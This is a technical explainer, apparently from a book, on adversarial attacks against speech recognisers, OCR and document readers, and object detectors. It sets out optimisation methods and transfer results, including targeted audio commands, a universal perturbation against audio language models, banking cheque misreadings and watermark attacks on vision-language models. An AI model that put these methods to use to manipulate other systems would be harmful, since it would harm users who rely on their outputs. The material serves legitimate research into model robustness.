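| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | a |
| blank | blank | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | (nothing) |

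The text "a" has a probability of 0.18 + 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.72. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that, or 0.33. A real recording has too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently, and the loss has a derivative for every frame. In this example, raising the probability of "a" by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.010 in the first frame and 0.006 in the second. An attacker therefore doesn't have to decide in advance where in the recording each letter should go.

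The recogniser needs to find the most probable text, but there are too many candidates to check them all. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame and reduces the result. In this example, it chooses "a" and then the blank, which reduces to "a". Beam search follows several alignments at once and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to the same text. The two methods can give different results. If "a" had a probability of 0.4 in both frames and the blank 0.6, greedy decoding would choose the blank twice and output nothing, although "a" would have a total probability of 0.64.

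### Two stages of optimisation

The first stage is the penalty method from the image attack, with the CTC loss in place of the classifier's loss:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at most τ

Here t is the target phrase. Loudness is the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording, in decibels. At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. Minimising the peak directly tends to make the optimiser oscillate without settling. Carlini and Wagner therefore minimise the perturbation's squared size while keeping its loudness below a cap τ, which starts high. They lower the cap whenever they find a solution and stop when they can't find another.

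The gradient has to pass back through the LSTM and the preprocessing to the individual sound samples. Earlier attackers had found it hard to pass gradients through the preprocessing and had built their audio one frame at a time. Carlini and Wagner differentiate through both stages and adjust the entire recording at once, for up to 5,000 steps.

The CTC loss wastes some of the perturbation. In the two-frame example both decoders already output "a", but the loss is still 0.33, so the optimiser would go on making the sound more "a"-like. The second stage removes this waste. It takes the alignment that the first stage arrived at, holds it fixed, and gives each frame i a margin loss:

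Lᵢ = max( highest score among the other symbols − score of the target symbol, 0 )

The published formula has the two scores reversed, but the explanation beside it is correct. The loss drops to zero once the target symbol has the highest score, and the optimiser then stops altering that frame. Each character also gets its own weight cᵢ, because some are harder to produce than others. A single weight large enough for the hardest character would be larger than necessary for the easy ones.

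The improved version is reliable only against greedy decoding, because its loss falls to zero once the target token is the most likely one in each frame. Suppose an attacker wants two frames to produce silence, and in each the blank has a probability of 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. The margin loss is zero, so the optimiser stops. A greedy decoder outputs nothing, but beam search adds the probabilities of every alignment that produces "a", which total 0.64, and outputs "a". The CTC loss for silence would still be 1.02, so the first-stage attack would continue optimising. When Carlini and Wagner ran their improved examples through beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original phrase, but didn't match the target exactly.

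### What it took to change a transcript

Carlini and Wagner attacked 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech, with ten incorrect target phrases for each. They counted an attempt as successful only if the transcript matched the target exactly, and all 1,000 attempts succeeded.

| Task | Mean distortion | Peak, as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
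| Chosen phrase, fixed alignment | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Chosen phrase from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The third row shows the fastest possible output, since DeepSpeech produces one symbol per frame. The low figure for silence helps explain why longer recordings were easier to attack. They contain more sounds, and deleting the unwanted ones takes less distortion than creating new ones. One example took about an hour to generate on a single graphics card, though the card could work on ten at a time.

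A distortion of −31 dB is roughly the difference in loudness between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. In 95% of the examples, the distortion was between −45 dB and −15 dB. At −15 dB, the noise peaks at 18% of the recording's level. A listener would probably notice the louder distortions.

The one-step sign attack failed to produce chosen phrases. The loss fell quickly at first along the attack's direction, but levelled off well above about 10, the value at which the transcript matched the chosen phrase. This counts against the linear explanation of adversarial examples, at least for this recogniser, whose preprocessing and long chain of LSTM steps make it highly nonlinear. The sign attack could still cause untargeted errors such as misspelt words, but these are of little use to an attacker.

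The examples were also fragile. Random noise too weak to affect normal speech recognition destroyed the chosen transcript. Surviving such noise required about 10 dB more distortion, and surviving MP3 compression required about 15 dB more. MP3 compression has no useful derivative, so Carlini and Wagner computed the gradient as if compression left the sound unchanged. Individual steps were probably wrong, but on average they pointed in a useful direction.

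### Why the phrases rarely transferred

Carlini and Wagner didn't test their examples on other recognisers. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *The Faults in our ASRs* (ASR is automatic speech recognition), under conditions that favoured the attacker. They trained several copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, then used Carlini and Wagner's method to compute 17,243 examples with targets such as "open the door". None produced its phrase on another copy, even when the copies shared a random seed, and the phrases weren't among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts either. Another 239,968 examples, made with projected gradient descent, all failed too.

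Abdullah, Warren and colleagues attribute the failure to transfer to graphics processors, which introduce small random differences into training, so that even identical settings produce different networks. That can't be the whole reason, because image classifiers also differ between training runs, yet adversarial images still transfer between them. An easier, more informative test used the recogniser's own second choice as the target, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". In that test, 40% of the high-confidence examples transferred, compared with 6.5% of the quieter, low-confidence ones.

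To find the cause, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, built a toy recogniser for nine spoken digits and changed one part at a time. They trained five copies of each version and measured how often a targeted example worked on the other four:

| Version | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Original toy recogniser | 42% |
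| Trained layers instead of fixed preprocessing | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a sequence | 99% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 4% |

The last figure is close to what multiplication predicts. If each digit transfers 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four will transfer 3% of the time. At that rate a fifteen-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. The recurrent layer matters too, but on this evidence the length of the output matters more. However, the toy model is very different from a real recogniser. The researchers used it because the transfer rate on the full DeepSpeech was 0% whichever part they removed.

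Some evidence suggests that the attacks also contributed to the poor transfer. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) reports that five of ten commands computed on an early DeepSpeech transferred to other models after the attack had made them robust to noise. Ten commands is a small sample, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that stronger examples transfer better. The older white-box attacks transferred poorly to commercial services. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) compares three of them, and the best had an average transfer rate of 22%.

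### Recognisers that share their features

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues expected real recognisers to remain safe from targeted transfer. Within the year, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found a large exception in recognisers that begin with self-supervised pretraining. Many newer recognisers, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, are trained this way. The network first learns to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings, then learns to transcribe, usually with the CTC loss. These networks are Transformers, with no recurrent layers.

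Olivier and colleagues computed adversarial examples for 85 recordings using the summed losses of two such models, and used a third to choose which version of each perturbation to keep. They also left on dropout, which disables random parts of the network at each step and keeps the perturbation from relying on quirks of the surrogate. Without dropout, the attack worked faster on the surrogate but no longer transferred to other models.

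They scored transfer as 100% minus the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the target phrase. The score was 50% to 81% on six models whose pretraining data resembled the surrogates', about 20% on two with different pretraining data, and 6% to 7.5% on four without self-supervised pretraining. These figures include partial credit for partly correct phrases, so they aren't comparable with Carlini and Wagner's 100%, which counted only exact matches.

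The models in that comparison differ in many ways, so Olivier and colleagues also trained the wav2vec 2.0 design without pretraining. Adversarial examples from well-trained surrogates made pretrained versions produce 25% to 47% of the target's characters correctly, compared with 7% to 11% for versions without pretraining. The versions without pretraining were also much worse at ordinary transcription. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because pretrained versions that were just as inaccurate, having seen very little labelled speech, still produced 37% to 43% of the target's characters.

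Their explanation depends on how specific the target is. English has about 10²⁶ possible five-word sequences, compared with ten labels in a small image dataset, and producing one exact sequence requires the attacker to manipulate many of the features the network has learned. The adversarial example transfers to another network only if that network has learned most of the same features. A network that learns only to transcribe needs just any sufficient subset of them, while one that must predict the sound has to learn nearly all of them, so two networks of the second kind share more features.

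Two small experiments support the first half of this. When the attack only had to add "But" to the front of a transcript, 18% of examples transferred between recognisers without pretraining. On an image classifier, transfer fell from over 30% to about chance as the attacker tried to control more of the label ranking. Nobody measured the overlap in features directly, so the second half remains a hypothesis. It does fit the results of a later paper, *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025), which improved transfer to three modern recognisers by steering perturbations towards low-level acoustic features that different designs share.

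### From a loudspeaker to a microphone

Carlini and Wagner fed their files directly to the recogniser, and the examples stopped working when they played them aloud. A room adds echoes that depend on its size and on where the loudspeaker and microphone stand. Later attackers dealt with this by averaging the loss over many simulated rooms:

minimise the average over rooms r of L( r ∗ (x + δ), t )

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds the echoes of room r to the sound. Convolution is differentiable, so the gradient passes through it. At each step the attacker draws a new room at random.

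Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used this method on Lingvo, an LSTM recogniser that outputs its transcript one symbol at a time and doesn't use CTC. Their examples worked in simulated rooms, but they acknowledge that the attack didn't fully work when played aloud in real ones. They had more success in hiding the perturbation. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, so they calculated how loud the perturbation could be at each moment without being heard, and penalised only the part above that threshold. When these recordings were fed directly to the recogniser, it transcribed every full-sentence target.

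The usual measures of perturbation size are poorly suited to sound. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter (2019) made DeepSpeech transcribe 100 out of 100 recordings as "open the door", both with and without masking. Masking made the perturbation stronger, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, but the score on an automatic measure of speech quality, which runs up to 4.5, rose from 3.3 to 4.0. They also report that their examples still worked when played through a real loudspeaker in several settings. *Imperio* (2019) extended playback attacks to Kaldi, a partly neural recogniser, without any measurements of the room.

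These were still laboratory attacks. According to a review by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, an attacker who wanted to play clean-sounding examples aloud needed white-box access and sometimes hours of computation, and the examples worked only at short range and were sensitive to background noise.

### Recognisers in use in 2025 and 2026

Whisper, which OpenAI trained on about 680,000 hours of speech, has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the transcript word by word, using what it has already written. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this design stops perturbations computed on CTC models. To disrupt live speech, their attack uses a language model to forecast the speaker's next words, and a generator trained on wav2vec 2.0's gradients turns the forecast into three seconds of noise. The noise raised wav2vec 2.0's word error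 rate from 2% to as much as 35.6% when there was no delay, but the system took 0.6 seconds on average to produce it. With the same amount of speech as input, the error rate was 16.3% after a half-second delay and 18.9% after a full second.

The same noise raised HuBERT's error rate from 2% to as much as 19%, but Whisper's stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder uses context to override damaged sound, that its preprocessing differs from that of the CTC models, and that its encoder can use the clean speech on either side of the noise. They didn't test these explanations separately. They also didn't use Whisper to compute the noise, so the result doesn't show that Whisper can withstand a white-box attack.

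Attackers have trained a short sound clip that makes Whisper end its transcript early when added to the start of almost any recording. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) shows how to make the clip less audible for attacks on the smaller models. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack computed on a small Whisper model that transferred to other sizes of Whisper and to recognisers outside the Whisper family. The recognisers made substantial errors, while people transcribing the altered speech had a word error rate of only 5.47%. This attack alters features of the speech and then resynthesises the voice. It isn't limited to adding a small perturbation, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the other attacks.

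Most of these newer attacks are untargeted, and the damage can be severe. In an example from *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), an attack made a large Whisper model transcribe "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home" as a passage about the Olympics that ended by repeating "have fun watching people" three times. The word error rate was 250%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. Random noise changed only "roaming" to "blooming".

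Researchers have extended targeted attacks to audio language models, which answer speech as well as transcribe it. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) addresses whether one perturbation could turn any recording into a chosen phrase, a question Carlini and Wagner had left open. The attacker needs gradients only from the model's audio encoder. A single perturbation for "Unlock the door" succeeded 92.6% of the time on average across collections of recordings not used to train it, and one for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" succeeded 72.8% of the time.

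Adversarial audio can still fail when it is played through a speaker. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), researchers played targeted noise from a laptop's speaker and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, a model with public weights. The attack never worked unless they had randomly altered the sound during optimisation.

The weights of commercial recognisers aren't public, so attacks on them depend on transfer from other models. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents untargeted perturbations meant to protect speakers' privacy, with high success rates on four commercial services. The evaluation left out recordings for which a service returned no transcript, on the assumption that the service had detected something abnormal. An empty transcript protects a speaker's privacy as well as a wrong one does, but an attacker who wanted a command carried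 out would have failed.

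## A text reader that mistakes one printed word for another

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of text into characters that a computer can search and process. Many OCR programs work much like DeepSpeech. A recurrent network, trained with the CTC loss, reads along the line. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) made Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR program, read printed words as their opposites. Their method was similar to the one Carlini and Wagner used on DeepSpeech at about the same time.

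Tesseract finds the text on a page, cuts it into lines and rescales each line before passing it to a neural network. The network starts with a convolutional layer, which responds to small patterns, and a pooling layer, which shrinks the image to a third of its height and width. Four LSTM layers follow. The first runs vertically and condenses each column of the shrunken image into 64 numbers. The other three run along the resulting sequence, one of them backwards. The network then outputs a probability for each of 111 symbols at each column, and beam search turns these probabilities into text.

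The attack minimises a weighted sum of the CTC loss and the squared distortion:

minimise c · CTC(x′, t) + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

Here t is the target text. For single words, Song and Shmatikov set c to 20 and took 1,000 gradient steps. To keep the pixels in range, they used Carlini and Wagner's tanh substitution, which becomes x′ = tanh(w) because Tesseract's pixel values run from −1 to 1. The published formula has an extra division by two, which would confine the pixels to half their range. Song and Shmatikov computed the gradients on their own copy of the network, loaded with Tesseract's public weights, then tested the images on Tesseract itself.

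### Why letters can't be attacked one at a time

As with speech, the whole output must match the target in length and in every character. Song and Shmatikov report that adversarial images of individual letters, prepared once and pasted in wherever they are needed, don't work on Tesseract.

A perturbation that works in one word may fail in another because the network's state depends on the surrounding text. Suppose an attacker has found a perturbation of the letters "in" that makes Tesseract read "include" as "exclude". The same perturbation may not turn "internally" into "externally". The layer that reads from right to left has already processed "clude" when it reaches "in" in the first word, and "ternally" in the second, so the network represents the same two letters with different numbers. Even to change a whole word, the attacker needs a new perturbation for each document, because the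 neighbouring words on the line change.

### Opposites that look alike

An untargeted attack on a text reader may produce gibberish, which anyone reading the output will notice. Song and Shmatikov therefore looked for words with similar spellings and opposite meanings. They took 120 pairs of antonyms, such as "hire" and "fire" or "ascend" and "descend", from the dictionary database WordNet. Both words in a pair had to be the same part of speech, so that the altered sentence stayed grammatical. They also limited the edit distance, which is the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. The limit was two for words of up to five letters, three for six to nine letters, and four for longer words.

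They printed the words in 16 fonts. Tesseract read the attacked word as its antonym in about 93% of cases on average, ranging from 79% in plain Courier to 97% in several bold and italic fonts. The average Euclidean distortion was between 2.7 and 3.4. On Tesseract's scale, turning one black pixel white is a distortion of 2, so a distortion of 3 equals flipping just over two pixels, though the attack spreads the change over more pixels than that.

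The whole-document tests used Hillary Clinton's published emails. Words from the antonym list appear in 2,207 of the 7,945 emails, about three per email. In Tesseract's output for one email, the date of a dinner changed from "Tuesday, May 19" to "Thursday, May 21", five minutes became 50, and the sender's name changed from Terry to Jerry. In its output for another, "increase" became "decrease" in a NATO statement welcoming a decision to increase American forces in Afghanistan. These are selected examples, with no success rate reported for emails in general. They are still worrying, because a sentence with a wrong date or number reads normally.

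### Programs that use the text

A person could see the new words that were swapped into film reviews. An attack through OCR avoids this weakness because the page looks almost unchanged to a person, and only the program that receives Tesseract's output gets the altered text. If nobody reads that output, it doesn't have to make sense.

Song and Shmatikov used such misreadings to fool programs that classify text. For each word, their algorithm tries every dictionary word within a small edit distance and notes which replacement most lowers the score of the correct class. It then makes these replacements, starting with the most damaging, until the classifier misclassifies the text. Finally, it computes an image that makes the text reader Tesseract output the new text. In one film review, "fun" became "junk" and "best" became "mess", and the classifier's score for a positive review fell from 0.91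 to 0.07.

| Text in the image | Target text produced | Distortion per changed word |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 92% | 3.04 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 88.7% | 3.25 |
| Newsgroup posts | 84.8% | 2.56 |
| Film reviews used as training data | 91.3% | 2.06 |

The accuracy of the two review classifiers fell from 100% to 5% and 0%, but these tests used only reviews for which the word replacements were already known to work. They measure how reliably the image makes the text reader output the chosen words, not how often the whole attack would succeed on a new review. To reverse the classification of the short reviews with over 90% confidence, the algorithm had to replace about 30% of the words, compared with 1% to 2% for an even more confident reversal on the long reviews. Researchers later applied the same kind of attack to the AdChoices logo, which an ad blocker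 had recognised using OCR.

### Letting the optimiser set the weight

The constant c is a nuisance, because the best value differs from image to image and each trial value requires a new run. Yuan, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, made the weights part of the optimisation. Their target was a convolutional and recurrent network that reads single words cropped from photographs, such as shop signs. They minimised

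‖x′ − x‖₂² / λ₁² + CTC(x′, t) / λ₂² + log λ₁² + T log λ₂² + 1/λ₂²

where T is the number of columns the network reads. The optimiser adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ along with the image. It could shrink the first two terms by making both very large, but the logarithms penalise that. For a given squared distortion D, the best λ₁² is D itself, so the distortion gets a weight of 1/D. Halving the squared distortion therefore doubles the weight on reducing it further.

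The attack succeeded on 100% of images in two standard collections and 99.96% in a third. It needed between a sixth and a third of the steps of a search over three trial weights, but produced 8% to 33% more distortion. The targets were common words of the same length as the original, so "IMPORTED" could be read as "BUSINESS". Song and Shmatikov's targets had to look somewhat like the original word. The difference may be due to Tesseract, which rejects images it classifies as too noisy.

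Yuan and colleagues also tracked the alignment between columns and characters during the attack. They trained the network on strings of handwritten digits and used the attack to insert, replace or delete one digit, testing each operation on 100 images. The alignment mostly changed only around that digit, and usually settled within 100 steps. The remaining steps only made the perturbation smaller. This supports Carlini and Wagner's decision to fix the alignment in the second stage of their speech attack. Although neighbouring letters affect which perturbation will work, a successful perturbation can leave the network's reading of those letters unchanged.

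### Noise, paper and other readers

Developers train speech recognisers to cope with background noise, but Tesseract is designed for clean print and outputs nothing if an image looks too noisy. It rejected an altered image of "implicitly" with a distortion of only 2.34, less than the average for successful attacks. In Song and Shmatikov's tests on 500 images of words, the rejection rate rose with the distortion.

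Printed attacks are difficult because a perturbation has to be strong to survive printing and scanning. Song and Shmatikov optimised over several image scales and pushed the CTC loss very low, then printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it. In the one success they show, Tesseract read "superiority" as "inferiority". The distortion was 14.3, about five times the usual amount, and the word looks dirty.

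The adversarial images didn't transfer to other text readers. The older version of Tesseract cuts each line into single characters and classifies them separately, without a recurrent network, so it is unsurprising that the attack failed there. OCRopus does use a recurrent network, but it first binarises the image, making every pixel either black or white. A white pixel that the attacker has darkened by a tenth becomes white again, so almost the whole perturbation disappears.

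Untargeted errors carry over to other readers more easily than targeted ones. *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020) describes perturbations computed on a convolutional reader trained with CTC and then tested on Tesseract. Tesseract also misread the perturbed text, but it produced the attacker's chosen text much less often than the original reader had. Some of its errors may not come from features the two readers share, since Tesseract handles any noise badly.

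### One black pixel

Binarisation removes faint perturbations, but a reader that uses it can still be attacked. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on black-and-white images, where the only possible change is to flip a pixel. The attack tries flipping individual pixels, keeps the flip that most reduces the reader's confidence in the correct text, and repeats. It doesn't use gradients. It flips only pixels on the edges of letters, to make the changes harder to notice, and it saves queries by first trying the neighbours of the last flipped pixel and the pixels that had a large effect in the previous round.

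They attacked Tesseract with 100 printed four-letter words, and counted a success only if the output was another English word. A single flip succeeded on about half of them. On Tesseract's scale that is a distortion of 2, less than the average for the gradient attack on greyscale words. The comparison is a little unfair, because the gradient attack had to produce a particular antonym, while this attack could produce any other dictionary word, and short words are spelled like many others.

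Random flips would not have worked nearly as well. For the word "idle", which took five flips, most of the possible flips made Tesseract more confident of the right answer.

Balkanski and colleagues then licensed the software that major American banks use to read cheques deposited by phone. One model reads the amount written in figures, another reads the amount written in words, and the software flags the cheque if the readings differ. An attacker must push both models to the same wrong amount. This worked on 19 of 111 cheques, including one for $401 that the software read as $701. The most confident misreadings required flipping an average of 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images about 1,000 pixels wide. They also required thousands of queries, which would be expensive and conspicuous. The changes don't have to survive printing, though, because a depositor can feed an image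 file to the banking app instead of a photo from the camera.

### Readers without a recurrent network

Newer text readers mostly use Transformers, which output text one token at a time, and gradient attacks work on them as well. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, tested TrOCR on handwriting. Untargeted perturbations too faint to notice caused more character errors than there were characters in the text, and targeted attacks were somewhat less successful. In the paper's example, TrOCR transcribes "not" as "now" in Asimov's law that a robot "may not injure a human being".

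Some models answer questions about a document without first transcribing it. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, using 1,000 documents related to invoices. The attacker knew the question in advance, as could happen if a company asked the same question about every invoice. On Donut, the ordinary cross-entropy loss stopped improving before the model gave the target answer, so they replaced it with a margin loss for each token, similar to the one Carlini and Wagner used on speech.

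Projected gradient descent made Pix2Struct give the exact target answer almost every time when each pixel could change by up to 8/255, and made Donut do so just under 80% of the time at 32/255. The targets were stock phrases such as "No Answer" and "Retry". When the attacker could change only a small square in the corner, the success rate stayed near 100% on Pix2Struct but fell below 20% on Donut. Controlling two answers at once on Donut was almost impossible. Pintore and colleagues expect the method to work equally well for false amounts of money, but they didn't test that.

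*When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (Han, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a language model and can answer questions about pictures. The attacker no longer needs to know the question. The attacker covers the page with the word "confidential" in a pale, repeating watermark and may change only the pixels inside its strokes, about 8% of the page. The encoder turns the page into a list of vectors, and the attack lowers the cosine similarity between each vector and its counterpart from the clean page. This similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

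A plain average over the vectors would let the optimiser neglect regions that the model can still read. Han and colleagues therefore divide the vectors into R groups with mean similarities s₁ to s_R, where negative similarities count as zero, and minimise

(1/β) · log( (1/R) Σ exp(β sᵣ) ), with β = 10

If one group has a similarity of 0.1 and another has 0.7, the second receives over 99% of the weight in the gradient. This weighting raised the attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-VL from 87.6% to 96.8%, counting only questions the model had answered correctly from the clean page. An ordinary watermark caused an error rate of 4%, and random noise in the same strokes caused one of 5%. The attack succeeded 71.9% of the time on InternVL2.5. Volunteers judged about 98% of the altered pages fully readable.

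The watermark doesn't work by covering letters. When Han and colleagues placed it mostly in the blank parts of the page, it still succeeded 99% of the time on Qwen but only 22% on InternVL, which cuts the page into tiles. In a separate test on MinerU2.5, which converts pages into structured text, the attack mainly broke the step that finds the blocks of text. When given the block positions from the clean page, MinerU2.5 read the altered letters almost perfectly.

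Transfer depended heavily on how closely the models were related. These are the percentages of wrong answers:

| Computed on | Tested on | Ordinary watermark | Adversarial watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (Mistral version) | LLaVA (Vicuna version) | 24.2 | 66.3 |
| InternVL 8B | InternVL 2B | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | 6.1 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 7B | InternVL 8B | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| InternVL 8B | Qwen 7B | 5.2 | 11.4 |

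Across model families, the attack added only three to six percentage points to the damage from an ordinary watermark. Resizing also weakened it. When Han and colleagues limited the longer side of the page to 1,280 pixels, its success rate on Qwen fell from 97.6% to 16.6%. Optimising the attack for several sizes at once raised the rate to only 32.9%.

### Attacks that see only the output

Attacks on modern text readers without access to their weights have had mixed results. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, estimated a gradient for DeepSeek-OCR by adding random noise to the page, subtracting the same noise, and comparing the two transcripts. None of the nine test pages met their criterion for success, a transcript at most 5% similar to the original, and they never made the model output a text they had chosen. On a separate demonstration page, the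 model fell into a loop and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. The attack used at most 181 queries per page, very few for an image with so many pixels, so the failure is weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker who had its weights.

A small experiment on 40 mathematical formulas was more successful. Yoshida, Adami and colleagues (2026), in *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition*, searched along the strokes of each formula for a few pixels that would confuse an open reader called pix2tex. They then gave the images to ChatGPT, running GPT-4. The share of formulas that it transcribed with a changed meaning rose from 28% to 70%. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and the researchers did not choose which errors it would make.

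Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, wanted to use such errors to stop students from copying assignments into a chatbot. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, their best query-based attack had little effect on Tesseract or EasyOCR. At 64/255, those two and the newer GOT-OCR2 got about half the characters wrong in the attacked lines. Stripes across the text, wider spacing and letters of varying opacity took less computation and often did more damage. But when EasyOCR got 56% of the characters wrong on pages altered this way, ChatGPT failed only 22% of the assignments, compared with 6% for clean pages. A language model can often guess the original wording of garbled text. It would be much less likely to correct a wrong date or an antonym that fits the sentence.

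## A two-stage detector attacked through thousands of candidate boxes

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, so an attacker only has to change that answer. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, classifies hundreds of proposed boxes, many of which cover the same object. If the attacker changes the label of one box around a dog, the detector may still label another box a few pixels to the left "dog". The attacker therefore has to find a single change to the picture that makes the detector misclassify nearly all of the boxes.

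Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation, which treats each proposal as a separate classification problem and attacks them all together. They also used the method on segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

### One loss for all the boxes

The attacker gives each proposal a wrong class to aim for. Xie and colleagues choose these classes by shuffling the list of classes at random for each picture, so in one picture every dog might become a train and every person a sofa. The loss adds up how far each proposal's true class is ahead of its assigned wrong class:

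L = Σₙ [ f_true(x, tₙ) − f_wrong(x, tₙ) ]

Here x is the picture, tₙ is the nth proposal, and f is the raw score the network gives a class before converting scores into probabilities. Reducing L lowers the scores of the true classes and raises those of the wrong ones. L is close to the margin loss that Carlini and Wagner used on image classifiers, summed over many boxes.

A proposal counts towards the sum only while the network still classifies it correctly. Xie and colleagues call these proposals the active set, and they work it out afresh in every round. Suppose a picture has three proposals and no other class scores higher than the two shown:

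| Proposal | True class | Wrong class | Lead of the true class | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | no |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | yes |

The second proposal is already wrong and drops out, so the active loss is 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. The attacker differentiates this loss with respect to every pixel and steps in the direction that lowers it. If the step brings the third proposal's scores to 1.2 and 1.3, that proposal drops out too, and the next step uses only the first. If the second proposal becomes correct again, it rejoins the sum. Without the active set, the attacker would waste part of each step on boxes that are already misclassified.

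Before each step, the attacker rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. If the largest derivative is 0.02 and another pixel has a derivative of 0.005, the attacker multiplies both by 25, and the two pixels move by 0.5 and 0.125. The fast gradient sign method would move both pixels by the same amount. The search ends when the active set is empty or after 150 rounds.

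The active set is empty once every proposal has a wrong label, even if that label isn't the one the attacker assigned. The assigned labels therefore guide the search, but the attack as a whole is untargeted.

The attack also has no fixed perturbation budget. A pixel could change by 75 levels over the limit of 150 rounds, but most pictures need far fewer rounds, with an average of 47 for one detector and 41 for another. Under 1% of pictures reached the limit with proposals still active. Chow, Liu and colleagues reran the attack in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) and measured a maximum change of about 6 levels.

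### The boxes move

The search uses a fixed list of proposals, which the detector's first stage generated from the original picture. The gradient therefore doesn't have to pass through that stage's non-maximum suppression (NMS), which would block it. But when the detector runs on the altered picture, its first stage generates new proposals, and Xie and colleagues found that the second stage may classify those correctly.

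An attacker can't cover every box the detector might propose, because a picture of 500 by 375 pixels contains about 8.8 billion different rectangles.

Xie and colleagues instead made the list much denser by raising the NMS threshold during the search. NMS drops a box when its intersection over union (IoU) with a higher-scoring one exceeds this threshold. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the average number of boxes per picture from about 300 to about 3,000. If a square 100 pixels wide is shifted sideways, its IoU with the original is 0.7 after a shift of about 18 pixels and 0.9 after about 5. With the higher threshold, a new box is therefore likely to lie within a few pixels of one on which the attack already fools the network. The two boxes contain almost the same part of the picture, so the network will probably make the same mistake on both.

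The attacker keeps only the boxes from this list that have an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and give that object's class a confidence above 0.1. Boxes showing only background stay out of the loss, so the attack isn't designed to create objects where there are none.

The evidence suggests that errors spread from one box to its neighbours, though this isn't guaranteed. Xie and colleagues found that a higher threshold made the attack stronger but required more rounds of search.

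### Accuracy before and after

The tests ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 object classes. Two versions used ZFNet as their backbone, the part that extracts features from the picture, and two used the larger VGG-16. In each pair, one detector was trained on the benchmark's 2007 pictures and the other on its 2007 and 2012 pictures.

The attack cut mean average precision (mAP) from 58.70 to 3.61 on the ZFNet detector trained on the 2007 pictures, and from 69.14 to 5.92 on its VGG-16 counterpart. The perturbation averaged only about half a brightness level per pixel.

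As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which moved the pixel changes without altering their size, and added the result to the same picture. The two detectors then scored 58.33 and 68.68, almost the same as with no attack, so noise of that size alone doesn't make them fail. The control doesn't show whether the shuffled perturbation failed because it no longer lined up with the objects or because shuffling destroyed any fine texture in it. Sliding the intact perturbation sideways would have separated these two explanations.

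The detectors with more training data did better on clean pictures but worse under attack, falling to 1.95 and 3.36. This may be a coincidence, since there were only two pairs of networks.

### Which detectors the perturbations fooled

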